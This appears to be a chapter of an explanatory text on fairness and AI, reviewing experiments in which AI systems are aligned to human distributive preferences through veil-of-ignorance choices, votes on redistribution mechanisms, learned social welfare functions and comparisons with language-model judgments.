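A further difficulty, which applies to individuals as well, is that choosing a society behind the veil also means choosing a lottery for oneself. Someone who cares only about her own income could therefore choose any of the three societies, depending on her attitude to risk. If she doesn't mind risk, she will choose A, which has the highest average income. If each doubling of her income adds the same amount to her well-being, lotteries A, B and C are worth as much to her as guaranteed incomes of $22,400, $22,700 and $19,700, so she will choose B. If she is so cautious that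 only the worst case matters, she will choose C.

Aversion to risk and aversion to inequality are connected beyond this example. As *Biases in choices about fairness* recounts, William Vickrey showed in 1945 that greater aversion to risk implies greater aversion to inequality in the standard mathematics of utility, and Christopher Chambers showed the converse in 2012. Surveys also find that the two attitudes are correlated. Although the veil prevents people from favoring a known position, they may therefore still choose out of self-interest, to protect themselves against a bad draw.

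One way to separate fairness from caution is to compare choices that affect other people with choices over the same lottery that affect only the chooser. In an experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, participants behind a veil of ignorance gave more priority to the worst-off when other people's payments were also at stake than when only their own were. Attitudes to risk are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

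### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), researchers at the AI company DeepMind, applied the veil to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people for a game about harvesting trees. Each participant joined a group with three other players, who were in fact computer programs, and a random draw gave each player a good or a poor position for harvesting. The participant chose whether the group's AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who were already doing well.

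Some participants knew their position when they chose and others did not. The last column of the table compares the two groups' odds of telling the assistant to help the disadvantaged.

| Study | Participants | Version | Odds behind the veil, relative to a known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Text description of the game | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 times as high |
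| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

Multiplying the odds by 2.6 would turn an even split between the principles into 72% in favor of helping the disadvantaged. The two larger studies give the most reliable estimates. The estimate from study 1 is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

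Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness, not caution, explains the effect. In study 1, participants' attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2%. This comparison is less conclusive than it looks because participants explained their choices afterwards, and someone who had chosen to help the disadvantaged could naturally write "it was fair" whatever their real reason. Answers to a general questionnaire about risk have no such built-in connection to the choice.

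Studies 4 and 5 also leave room for doubt. When participants in study 4 knew that the other players were programs, there was nobody to treat fairly, yet the veil still had an effect. People may apply a habit of fairness to programs, but caution would produce the same result. In study 5, participants could still see charts of the outcomes but no longer read that one principle helped the "most disadvantaged". That wording may explain much of the veil's effect in the other studies, although study 5 was too small to rule out a moderate effect without it.

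The researchers also tested whether people would stand by their choice by moving them to a new position after the game and asking if they would choose the same principle again. In study 2, the most informative group was the participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and benefited, but would now lose from the same choice. In this group, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

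This difference could have arisen even if the veil strengthened no one's commitment. Participants who knew they were disadvantaged had a selfish reason to choose the principle that helped them, and those who chose it for that reason would probably drop it when their position improved. Participants behind the veil didn't know whether the principle would help them, so fewer of them probably chose it for selfish reasons. Still, the 66% kept the principle against their own interests, which is better evidence that they believe in it than their original choice was.

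The experiment can't show which of the three fairness ideals the participants held. Chance decided the positions, so strict and liberal egalitarians would both have reason to help the disadvantaged. Neither option let each player keep what they harvested.

Google DeepMind (2023) presented the veil as a way to find consensus among people with different opinions. The researchers were more cautious in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), telling PsyPost that how to decide fairly which values to build into AI remained an open question. They also wanted the experiment repeated with other applications of AI and in more regions and cultures.

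Later work has moved from choosing principles for AI to studying the judgments of AI systems themselves. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) compares how humans and language models judge classic moral dilemmas, varying how the people involved are related and how much the judge knows about who they are. In the harvesting game, the veil hides the participant's own position. A language model judging a dispute between strangers has no position to hide, so withholding their identities can remove a bias for or against them but not a personal stake.

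## An AI system trained on players' votes

In the harvesting game, participants chose between two principles that DeepMind researchers had written. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), another team at DeepMind, gave participants no principles in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Participants played an investment game under two redistribution mechanisms, which are rules that turn players' contributions and starting endowments into payments, and then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The researchers trained an AI system to design a mechanism that would win such votes. They call this method "Democratic AI", and later projects have built on it.

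### The game

Four players take part. At the start of every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three all receive the same number, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The player who gets 10 coins is chosen at random, and these endowments stay the same throughout the game. When the endowments are unequal, the player with 10 coins is the rich player and the other three are the poor players.

Each player decides how many coins to keep and how many to contribute to a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism divides it among the four players. It can't redistribute the coins that players kept.

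Every group first played ten practice rounds in which the fund was shared equally, then ten rounds under each of two mechanisms, which the players knew only as referees. Nobody explained the referees' rules, so players had to work them out from their payouts. After the vote, each group played four more rounds. The chance of playing them under a given referee equaled that referee's share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The participants lived in Britain and the United States and earned up to £8.

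### One formula for three ideals

Koster and colleagues wrote the three familiar ideals as special cases of one formula. A player's payment from the fund is

*y* = *v* × (relative part) + (1 − *v*) × (absolute part)

absolute part = 1.6 × [*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *c*′]

relative part = 1.6 × (*C*/*P*) × [*w* × ρ + (1 − *w*) × ρ′]

Here *c* is the player's contribution, ρ is that contribution divided by her endowment, and *c*′ and ρ′ are the averages of these numbers for the other three players. *C* and *P* are the sums of all four contributions and of all four ratios. The factor *C*/*P* makes the payments add up to the fund. The parameter *w* determines how much a player's payment depends on her own contribution, and *v* determines whether contributions count in coins or relative to endowments.

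Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 3, while the poor players have 4 coins each and contribute all of them. The 15 contributed coins grow to 24, which the mechanisms divide as follows.

| Mechanism | *w* | *v* | Rich player is paid | Each poor player is paid | Final incomes, rich and poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 1/4 | any | 6 | 6 | 13 and 6 |
| Libertarian | 1 | 0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 11.8 and 6.4 |
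| Liberal egalitarian | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.2 and 7.3 |

A player can sincerely vote for a mechanism without holding the ideal it is named after. In this example, the rich player still has the 7 coins she kept, so equal shares of the fund leave the most unequal incomes, and the liberal egalitarian mechanism leaves the most equal ones. A strict egalitarian who cares about final incomes, and not just about the fund, should therefore vote for the liberal egalitarian mechanism.

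The mechanisms also affect how large the fund becomes. Under strict egalitarian sharing, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4, because the 1.6 coins are split four ways, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Under the libertarian mechanism she gets back the full 1.6 and should contribute everything.

Under the liberal egalitarian mechanism, the rich player's best choice depends on how poor the others are. If all four players contribute everything, their relative contributions are equal, so they share the fund equally. When the poor players have 4 coins each, the rich player gets 1.6 × 22 / 4 = 8.8 coins, less than the 10 she could have kept. When they have 6 coins each, she gets 11.2, so she gains by taking part.

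Koster and colleagues observed 756 people under these three mechanisms. Contributions generally fell over time under strict egalitarian sharing and rose under the libertarian mechanism. Under the liberal egalitarian one, players with 2 or 4 coins soon learned to contribute more, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat. To win poorer players' votes, a mechanism has to give them a good share of the fund without discouraging the rich player, who can contribute the most.

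### How the system learned

The researchers started with 4,809 ten-round games from pilot studies. They trained neural networks to imitate the players by predicting how many coins a player would contribute next, based on what all four had contributed and received so far.

These simulated players also had to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each mechanism had paid her relative to her endowment, so Koster and colleagues wrote this into a formula:

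probability of voting for A = 1 / (1 + *e* raised to the power −1.4 × (*R*ᴬ − *R*ᴮ))

*R* is the sum over the ten rounds of the player's payment from the fund divided by her endowment. If a player whose endowment is 4 coins a round receives 4 more coins in total from A than from B, she has an 80% probability of voting for A.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train another neural network, which tried out ways of dividing the fund and adjusted itself to win more simulated votes. Its only inputs were the endowments and contributions of the current round. Over 10,000 updates, each based on 2,048 simulated votes, it learned to compete with the liberal egalitarian mechanism, which had won a simulated tournament among mechanisms from the formula above. New groups of people then voted between the learned mechanism and its rivals, and the researchers used their games to improve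 the simulated players and train the network again.

No simulated voter's choice depended on what anyone else received. Dividing by the endowment only changes how sensitive a player is to each coin, because she has the same endowment under both mechanisms, though it can look like a concern for fairness. A player with an endowment of 2 coins reacts five times as strongly to each coin as one with 10.

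The formula doesn't quite measure self-interest either, because it leaves out the coins a player keeps. A rich player who contributes 10 coins and gets 8.8 back has a higher *R* than one who contributes nothing and gets nothing, although she ends up with less money.

### The elections

In the main experiment, 2,508 people compared the learned mechanism with one of the three standard ones. Another 736 compared it with a mechanism trained on "rational" simulated players, who adjusted their contributions to raise their own immediate income instead of imitating people. The last three columns are calculated from the votes by position, which Koster and colleagues published.

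| Rival mechanism | Votes for the learned mechanism | Equal endowments | Unequal: poor players | Unequal: rich player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 71% | 72% | 44% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 62% | 77% | 22% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 65% | 50% | 56% |
| Trained on rational players | 57.2% | 48% | 56% | 71% |

(The counts by position against the libertarian mechanism add up to 716 votes and not the 740 in the total, which makes little difference to the percentages.)

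The learned mechanism beat all four rivals overall, but its lead over the liberal egalitarian one was small and came mostly from groups with equal endowments. In the two most unequal conditions combined, where the poor players had 2 or 4 coins, it received 47.4% of the votes against that rival. Koster and colleagues report no reliable difference in these conditions, but their tests were one-sided and so were not designed to detect whether the learned mechanism did worse.

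When endowments are equal, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian mechanisms are the same rule, since both pay 1.6 coins for every coin contributed. The learned mechanism beat this rule in both sets of groups, with 62% and 65% of the votes. These voters can't have been rewarding redistribution from rich to poor, because all players had the same endowment. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in a later review, *Deep mechanism design*, that the learned mechanism overpaid generous contributors in this condition, presumably so that players would learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

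### Against human referees

Koster and colleagues also tested whether people could divide the fund in a way that was as popular as the learned mechanism. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund, first among simulated players, and promised them £2 for every vote. Then 244 new players, in groups of one rich player with 10 coins and three poor players with 4 each, played one game under a human referee and another under the learned mechanism, without knowing which was which. The researchers delayed the mechanism's decisions so that players would not prefer it merely for being faster. The mechanism received 62.4% of the votes.

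The human referees responded less to contributions than the learned mechanism did. They were more reluctant to leave the rich player with very little, and they gave poor players too small a reward for contributing most of what they had. The learned mechanism was again more popular with poor players, winning 69% of their votes compared with 45% of rich players' votes.

The referees' divisions aren't reliable evidence of what they thought was fair. The referees earned money by winning votes, so one who thought the libertarian division fair had a reason to abandon it when three of the four voters were poor. They also had only a few practice games, compared with millions for the AI system, although Koster and colleagues reasonably point out that people have a lifetime of experience with sharing.

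### The rule it learned

Because the system had no memory of earlier rounds, the researchers could describe its rule by plotting payments against contributions. Like the liberal egalitarian mechanism, the system pays people mainly according to the share of their endowment they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. In the earlier example, the rich player who contributed 3 of her 10 coins would receive close to zero instead of 2.2, and each poor player would get nearly 8.

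The simulated voters responded only to their own payments, not to how free riders were treated. A threshold at one half could win their votes by inducing people to contribute more, which makes the fund larger, or by moving money from one rich player to three poor ones. Koster and colleagues therefore read too much into the rule when they conclude that the system in effect discovered that people in such dilemmas prefer mechanisms that punish free riders.

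The same applies to the rule's liberal egalitarian core. The system learned this rule from simulated voters who had no fairness ideal, so the rule doesn't show that the system had found out what people consider fair. Payment by relative contribution can win votes because it favors the poor majority while leaving the rich player some reason to contribute.

Human ideas of fairness may still have influenced the rule through the players' contributions. The simulated players imitated real people, some of whom may have stopped contributing because they thought they were being treated unfairly. In that case, the system would have learned to avoid divisions that make people stop contributing, without representing the ideal of fairness behind their reaction.

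### What the votes follow

Voters in this game have a stake in the outcome, and when endowments are unequal, three out of four are poor. A mechanism can therefore win by paying the majority well, regardless of what anyone thinks is fair. Comparing how rich and poor players voted can show how far this happened.

In elections between the learned mechanism and the libertarian one, 77% of poor players but only 22% of rich players chose the learned one. Chance decided who was rich, so the two groups should have started with much the same mix of fairness ideals, and they would have voted alike if everybody had voted by a fixed ideal.

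The calculation that gave the share of meritocrats in the spectator experiments also applies here. At least 55% of participants (77 minus 22) would have voted for the learned mechanism if they had been poor and for the libertarian one if they had been rich. The margin of error is about eight points, so roughly half the votes or more depended on how many coins participants were randomly given.

The remaining votes were not necessarily based on principle. A poor player who contributed little would have received almost nothing from the learned mechanism, so they had a selfish reason to prefer the libertarian one. A rich player who was slow to discover that the libertarian mechanism returned 1.6 coins for each coin contributed may have earned more under the learned one. Others may have voted carelessly. The data are more informative about how many people voted by position than about how many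 did not.

Having a stake in the outcome can change what someone sincerely believes is fair, so the gap doesn't show that people knowingly voted for their own financial gain.

The learned mechanism's victory over the libertarian one in the unequal conditions also depended on there being three poor voters for every rich one. If the rich and the poor had counted equally as groups, it would have received 49% of the vote, which is a tie.

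When the alternative was the liberal egalitarian mechanism, rich and poor players voted more alike on average. But the averages combine differences between them that ran in opposite directions, so the similarity may not mean that these votes had more to do with principle.

| Coins of each poor player | Poor players voting for the learned mechanism | Rich players voting for it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
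| 2 | 41% | 61% | 46% |
| 4 | 49% | 60% | 52% |
| 6 | 57% | 63% | 58% |
| 8 | 56% | 40% | 52% |

In the most unequal groups, the rich preferred the learned mechanism and most of the poor did not. When the poor had 8 coins, this pattern was reversed. Both differences are probably too large to be due to chance. So position mattered in these elections as well, which the pooled figures of 50% and 56% don't show. The system was trained to please the majority, yet it lost among the poorest voters, who made up three quarters of the electorate.

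In their own analysis of the votes, Koster and colleagues found that only a player's payment relative to her endowment significantly predicted votes in the comparisons with all four rivals. The group's total contributions weren't a significant predictor in any of them. Adding inequality or the payments to other players worsened the models' fit. After voting, participants also said which referee was better for them personally, which was fairer, which was better for everyone, and so on. The answer about personal benefit was by far the best predictor of their vote, and the researchers concluded that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested".

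Some of the evidence supports the second half of that conclusion. People favored the learned mechanism more than their payments could explain when it was up against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian mechanisms. The simulated voters gave the learned mechanism between 51% and 52% of their votes against the liberal egalitarian mechanism at every level of inequality, whereas real support ranged from 46% to 65%.

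This missing factor might be a fairness ideal. Players were more likely to vote for a referee they thought fairer, but this is weak evidence because they gave their opinions on fairness only after choosing, as in the harvesting game. Predictability might also explain the votes, since people considered the learned mechanism more predictable than some of its rivals. The mechanism's simulated popularity could also have been wrong, if the simulated players contributed the wrong amounts.

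### Why beating the rational mechanism doesn't settle it

The mechanism trained on rational players lost its contest even though it paid mainly the poor players and neglected the rich one. This seems at first to answer the question, and Koster and colleagues infer from it that people don't want a policy that serves only the poorer majority.

Selfish voters could have rejected it too. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the fund shrank so much that the poor also suffered. A poor voter who cared only about her own income would have had good reason to prefer a smaller share of a larger fund.

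The researchers also trained both mechanisms on the same kind of vote. According to the supplement to the preprint, they had the rational players vote by the formula derived from pilot studies with people, because they did not want to put the rational mechanism at an unfair disadvantage. The two sets of players differed only in how they contributed. The experiment can therefore show that predicting human contributions accurately helps, but not that human votes express anything beyond self-interest.

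The learned mechanism beat the rational one with 57.2% of the vote overall, but its win was less clear in the two most unequal conditions, where the rational mechanism should have had the most to offer the poor. There, 48% of poor players voted for the learned mechanism and 52% for the rational one, and the learned mechanism led only because 68% of rich players preferred it. It won more convincingly when the poor had 6 or 8 coins.

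### Learning the votes as well

Koster and colleagues built self-interest into the simulated voters by hand, a choice one could object to. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by largely the same team, removed that assumption and modelled how people vote using their actual votes.

The training began with a random mechanism. Each group played two games under it and voted for the one they preferred. The mechanism was the same in both games, so only the players' behavior differed. The researchers trained one model to imitate the contributions and another to predict the votes, used both to improve the mechanism, and repeated the process with new people. After seven rounds and 1,656 participants, further training made no meaningful difference. The final mechanism received 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian one, a result just short of statistical significance.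 It had used about a quarter as much data as the original system.

The new voting model could take into account what other players contributed and received, so in principle it could have learned that people vote for a mechanism that treats others well. But it added up these amounts with fixed weights, so it could not directly express an ideal that depends on ratios, such as payment in proportion to relative contribution. Balaguer and colleagues say it is unclear whether participants vote only to maximize their own welfare or also follow principles such as fairness.

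The new mechanism was similar to the old one, again with a threshold below which contributors got little or nothing. It is reassuring that the liberal egalitarian core evidently didn't depend on training against a liberal egalitarian opponent, but the similarity makes the problem of inference worse. Koster and colleagues had also obtained similar mechanisms when they varied how strongly simulated voters reacted to payments. If different assumptions about voters lead to much the same rule, we can't use the rule to work out which assumption is true.

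Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge a general version of this difficulty. A designer can imitate people's behavior, as in these projects, or try to infer what people want and assume that they pursue it. According to the review, the data may fail to identify the right model under either approach, and predictions can be poor in situations unlike those in the training data. A new mechanism creates such situations, and its designer needs good models of people before anyone can observe how they respond to it.

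Participants who know that a system will learn from their votes can also vote strategically to influence the mechanism it eventually produces. The original game ruled out strategic voting over the last four rounds, but it could not rule out this longer-term kind in a real application.

### Majorities and minorities

Koster and colleagues anticipate the objection that a system trained on majority votes would favor the many at the expense of the few. They reply that the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in most societies, and that they made the better-endowed players the minority to reflect this. They accept that the problem could be serious in other settings, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the system's objective, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy.

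The reply is fair within limits, but it amounts to admitting that the results are acceptable partly because the researchers decided who would be outnumbered. Adding protections would also require someone to decide what a minority is owed. Koster and colleagues had hoped that learning from votes would spare AI researchers from choosing such an objective themselves.

A simulation with AI voters shows what can happen without this safeguard. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language-model agents elect one of themselves to set taxes every simulated year. In a society of three workers, two repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. Any stable majority with a common interest could produce the same result, including one made up of human voters.

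Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling the project "democratic". They describe it as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also needs leadership, organized groups and deliberation. Deliberation matters to what votes reveal because people may change their minds when they hear each other's reasons, and the voters in the investment game never discussed what was fair. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, and hope that language models could help people reach agreement through discussion.

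Their review also asks whose preferences to learn when people disagree. They say the original project's use of a popular crowdsourcing platform and a simple majority risks excluding legitimate minority views. Possible remedies include choosing participants more carefully, selecting representatives by lot and using more sophisticated voting rules. These could change whose votes count and how, but even a better sample of stakeholders would still be voting on their own payments.

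Another option is for researchers to choose the system's goal themselves, which avoids having to interpret votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) again trained a system on simulated people, this time to manage a shared resource, but with the goal of maximizing the players' total return. As a result, the system learns nothing about how people think the return should be divided.

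To learn about fairness from votes, researchers could have people play in both positions and then vote, as spectators, on a mechanism for a group they will never join. If those votes still favored the learned mechanism over the libertarian one by a wide margin, self-interest could not explain the result.

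## Learning a distributive rule from many people's choices

Even if everyone voted as a spectator, somebody would still have to turn the votes into a rule. The Democratic AI study trained a neural network to win elections, which produced a popular mechanism but didn't explain what the voters considered fair. Another approach is to assume that each decision maximizes some social welfare function, which scores a distribution from the utilities of everyone in it, and to infer the function from the decisions.

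In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study when a distributive rule can be learned from past decisions and how much data it takes. Their example is American health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing schools protected medically vulnerable people but was hard on students and parents, so thousands of such decisions might reveal how the officials weighed some people's interests against others'. An algorithm that recovered the officials' rule could help explain their decisions or imitate them in new cases.

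### One number for a view of fairness

Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 each. A utilitarian, who adds up the utilities, prefers (3, 0), while someone who cares only about the worse-off person prefers (1, 1). Pardeshi and colleagues call the second person egalitarian, but her view is closer to Rawls's than to that of the strict egalitarian in the experiments, because she would also prefer (3, 2) to (1, 1).

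Both views are special cases of the power mean:

*M* = (*w*₁*u*₁ᵖ + *w*₂*u*₂ᵖ + ... + *w*ₙ*u*ₙᵖ) raised to the power 1/*p*

Here *u* is each person's utility, *w* is that person's weight (the weights add up to 1), and *p* is the number the algorithm has to learn. When *p* is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean. With equal weights, the two policies score as follows.

| *p* | What the score measures | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
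|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Lowest utility | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | Average utility | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | | 2.1 | 1 |
| ∞ | Highest utility | 3 | 1 |

The lower *p* is, the more weight the rule gives to people who have little. If *p* is above 1, the rule ranks an unequal distribution above an equal one with the same total.

Each choice rules out some values of *p*. The two policies score the same when *p* is about 0.63, so an official who chooses (1, 1) must have a lower *p*. If she also chooses (4, 1) over (2, 2), her *p* must be above 0.

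The parameter is closely related to the welfare weights that Capozza and Srinivasan estimated. If utility equals income, the value of one more dollar to a person is proportional to her income raised to the power *p* − 1. The median choices in their experiments then correspond to a *p* between 0.4 and 0.7.

### How many comparisons it takes

If the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so it doubles when the population goes from a thousand to a million. If the algorithm must also learn how much weight each person receives, the number of comparisons grows slightly faster than the population, and the same increase in population multiplies it by about 2,000. Pardeshi and colleagues warn that learning a rule for a whole country could require too much computation.

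Mistakes in the data further increase the number of comparisons needed. If a fraction *r* of the recorded choices is wrong at random, that number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*r*)². An error rate of 10% multiplies it by 1.6, a rate of 25% by 4, and a rate of 45% by 100, while at 50% the choices contain no information.

It is more realistic to assume that people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equally good. In the version that Pardeshi and colleagues use for this, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

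*M*ᴬ raised to the power *t* / (*M*ᴬ raised to the power *t* + *M*ᴮ raised to the power *t*)

where *t* measures how reliable the choices are. A utilitarian with a *t* of 2 would choose (3, 0) over (1, 1) 69% of the time. With a *t* of 0 she would choose at random.

The theoretical guarantees are very conservative. Even with two people and error-free choices, the published formula requires about seven million comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learned rule's error rate is within five percentage points of the best possible. In the example above, two well-chosen comparisons were enough to confine *p* to a narrow range, so the formula is more useful for showing how the data requirement grows than for estimating how much data a real project would need.

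The guarantees also concern how well the rule predicts decisions, which is not quite the same as learning what the decision-maker values. In simulations, the estimates of *p* varied more when the algorithm was given only comparisons than when it was given welfare scores, possibly because changing a negative *p* has little effect on the predictions. An algorithm could therefore predict an official's decisions well and still misestimate how much she favors the worst-off.

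These simulations used utilities that another team had estimated for 18 people involved in a food charity, including donors, volunteers and recipients. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a *p* and a set of weights, generated decisions from them, and checked whether the algorithm could recover both. This is a sensible test of the algorithm, but it can't show that real decision-makers follow a power mean. The charity example also makes it doubtful that fairness enters only through *p*. The estimated utilities depended on factors such as the poverty rate around a recipient organization and how much food it had recently received, so a volunteer who preferred to help poor neighborhoods was presumably already expressing a view about fairness.

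### The same payoffs with different histories

The power mean depends only on people's utilities, not on how those utilities arose, so it can't represent a meritocrat. Payoff-only models of individual preferences have the same limitation.

Suppose the algorithm observes a spectator's choices in the six-dollar experiment, treating dollars as utilities and weighting everyone equally. Every way of dividing the six dollars has the same average, so a rule with a *p* of 1 ranks them all equally. A lower *p* favors an equal split, and a higher one favors leaving the winner with everything. The algorithm therefore correctly infers a *p* below 1 for a strict egalitarian, but it infers a *p* above 1 for a libertarian. This wrongly implies that he prefers inequality, when he would be just as content to leave an equal division alone.

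The meritocrat splits the money equally if a lottery decided who got it, and leaves it with the more productive worker if productivity did. If she sees equal numbers of both cases, the algorithm's data show her choosing each of the same two options half the time. The best-fitting rule is then utilitarian and indifferent to how the money is divided, even though she may never have hesitated. More data would not help, because the algorithm is only guaranteed to get close to the best power mean, which is wrong about her half the time.

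Unequal weights help here only if the same person always deserves more, because each person keeps the same weight in every decision. One could instead count undeserved money as giving less utility, but whoever estimated the utilities would then have to know the decision-maker's fairness ideal in advance.

Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that imitating a decision-maker could raise ethical problems if the model is wrong. They argue that restricting the model to the family of power means reduces this risk, because these functions follow from plausible axioms. But if the decision-maker is a meritocrat, the restriction itself makes the model wrong.

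Experimenters can easily supply the missing information. Preuss and colleagues describe a fairness ideal as a function of the two workers' initial earnings and a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much luck determined those earnings. An algorithm given this number could learn to equalize the earnings when it is 1 and leave them unchanged when it is 0.

### What pooling does

Even with the right inputs, a system that learns one rule from many people has to combine choices based on different ideals. The 60-country study estimated that 37% of spectators were meritocrats, 37% libertarians and 27% strict egalitarians. The table shows what two simple systems would learn if everyone applied one of these ideals in its pure form and meritocrats left the more productive worker with all the money.

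| | After a lottery | When the more productive worker won |
|---|---|---|
| People who divide equally | 63% | 27% |
| People who leave the winner with everything | 37% | 73% |
| Loser's share if the system copies the majority | 50% | 0% |
| Loser's share if the system copies the average | 32% | 13% |

The system that copies the majority always follows the meritocratic rule, although only 37% of the people it learned from are meritocrats. It would learn the same rule from 49% libertarians, 49% strict egalitarians and 2% meritocrats, so its behavior doesn't show that most people believe in merit. Meritocracy is still easy to defend as a compromise. If people voted between two complete rules, it would presumably beat libertarianism by 63% to 37% with strict egalitarians' support, and strict egalitarianism by 73% to 27% with libertarians' support.

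The system that copies the average gives the loser about $1.90 after a lottery and 80 cents when the other worker was more productive. No pure type would make either choice. The system behaves like one of the "moderates" among the MBA students, who let the lottery winner keep part of the advantage and took less from the more productive worker. Its behavior could therefore come from a population of moderates or from one that contains none.

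Real spectators did not fit the table exactly. The average Gini coefficients reported by Il Sole 24 Ore imply that the loser received about 32% after a lottery, as in the table, but 16% when the more productive worker won. Each spectator also saw only one condition, so the types are inferred from group averages.

The choice of error measure can determine which of these two systems a developer gets. A model trained to minimize squared errors learns the average, while one scored on how often it picks the right option learns to copy the majority. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that maximizing accuracy is itself an unstated choice of welfare function. It treats correct predictions as the benefit to be shared and gives everyone equal weight, regardless of who receives the errors.

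The pooling example illustrates their point. If lottery and merit cases are equally common, the majority-copying system predicts about 68% of choices correctly, which is the best any system can do without knowing who is choosing. This overall figure hides how much accuracy differs between groups. The system predicts meritocrats' choices correctly every time, but those of libertarians and strict egalitarians only half the time.

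A system without data on the source of the inequality would do worse. With equal numbers of lottery and merit cases, 45% of all choices would be equal splits, so a system that copies the majority would always leave the winner with everything. If more than about 64% of the cases involved lotteries, it would always divide equally. The system would therefore follow a libertarian or a strict egalitarian rule depending on which cases the developer collected, even if the people and their principles stayed the same.

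The learned rule also depends on whose choices are included. A system that copied the majority in China, where the study classified 71% as libertarians, would be libertarian. Views can also differ within a country. In a representative sample of 15-year-olds in Norway, Almås and colleagues found significantly more strict egalitarians among those whose parents had both low incomes and little education, so a dataset with few such families would underestimate how common that view is.

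### Language models as judges of fairness

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many arguments about fairness, so they might already judge divisions much as people do. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models the same questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier experiment.

Each question described four pirates sharing ten items. The respondent was one of the pirates and knew what every item was worth to them. Some respondents said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate. In one example, the whole treasure was worth $236 to the respondent and their share was worth $73. That is more than a quarter, so the share was proportional, but the respondent might still have preferred another pirate's bundle. Economists call a division envy-free if nobody prefers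 anyone else's bundle.

Every person answered ten questions, and each model answered the same 1,500. The seven models in the main comparison agreed with the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The best possible score is well below 100% because people disagreed with one another. If three out of four people accept a share, a model that gives every respondent the same answer can match at most 75% of them. Larger and newer models were no better. Phi-4, a fairly small model, had the best score, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent in the test, reached 61%.

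Most of the models were stricter than people. When respondents saw only their own bundle and it was neither very small nor very large, people accepted it 80% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-5.6-Terra, 4% for Gemma-3 and 77% for one version of DeepSeek. When respondents could see all the bundles, most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did, and other divisions less often.

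The models were also less willing than people to make sacrifices. Most of the models never agreed to a swap that would help another pirate at their own expense, whereas a substantial share of people did. But the models agreed to more than 80% of swaps that would benefit both pirates, while people agreed to fewer than half.

Han and colleagues then examined the written reasoning of three models. When a model saw only its own bundle, it usually checked whether the bundle was worth a quarter of the total. When it had the option to swap, it mostly considered its own gain, unless the division was envy-free. The wording of the decision affected which standard the models applied, so a developer may choose a fairness criterion without noticing when phrasing the question. Fehr and Wu suspect a similar effect in people.

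The researchers also fine-tuned Phi-4 and Gemma-3, training the existing models further on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptable shares, but did so by giving the most common human answer, without distinguishing fair from unfair divisions. Gemma-3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%.

Han and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small and don't claim that fine-tuning fails in general. More data might teach a model to tell the divisions apart, but it would not by itself stop the model from copying the majority. Suppose a model learns that 75% of people accept a certain share. If it always gives its most probable answer, as the researchers made their models do where they could, it will accept that share every time. To represent the disagreement, it would have to report the 75% figure.

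The pirates had done nothing to earn the treasure, and the questions included no information about merit or need, so the results don't show whether language models are closer to meritocrats or libertarians. The models also had an imaginary stake in the outcome, because each judged its own share.

Two members of the same team, Hosseini and Khanna, had earlier asked models to divide goods and money between other people (*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, 2025). The models' divisions matched human preferences poorly, and the models failed to use money to compensate people who received less valuable goods. Some models chose very differently when they picked from a list of divisions instead of constructing their own. They may have been able to recognize a fair division but not calculate one, so a bad division is weak evidence that a model has bad principles.

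*Outraged AI* (2025) studies third-party fairness through punishment. People and models observed how one player treated another and could give up some of their own ten points to punish unfair behavior. The models gave more weight to emotion than to the points they would lose by punishing. This design measures how strongly an observer objects to a division but doesn't let the observer propose a better one.

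### Values and errors

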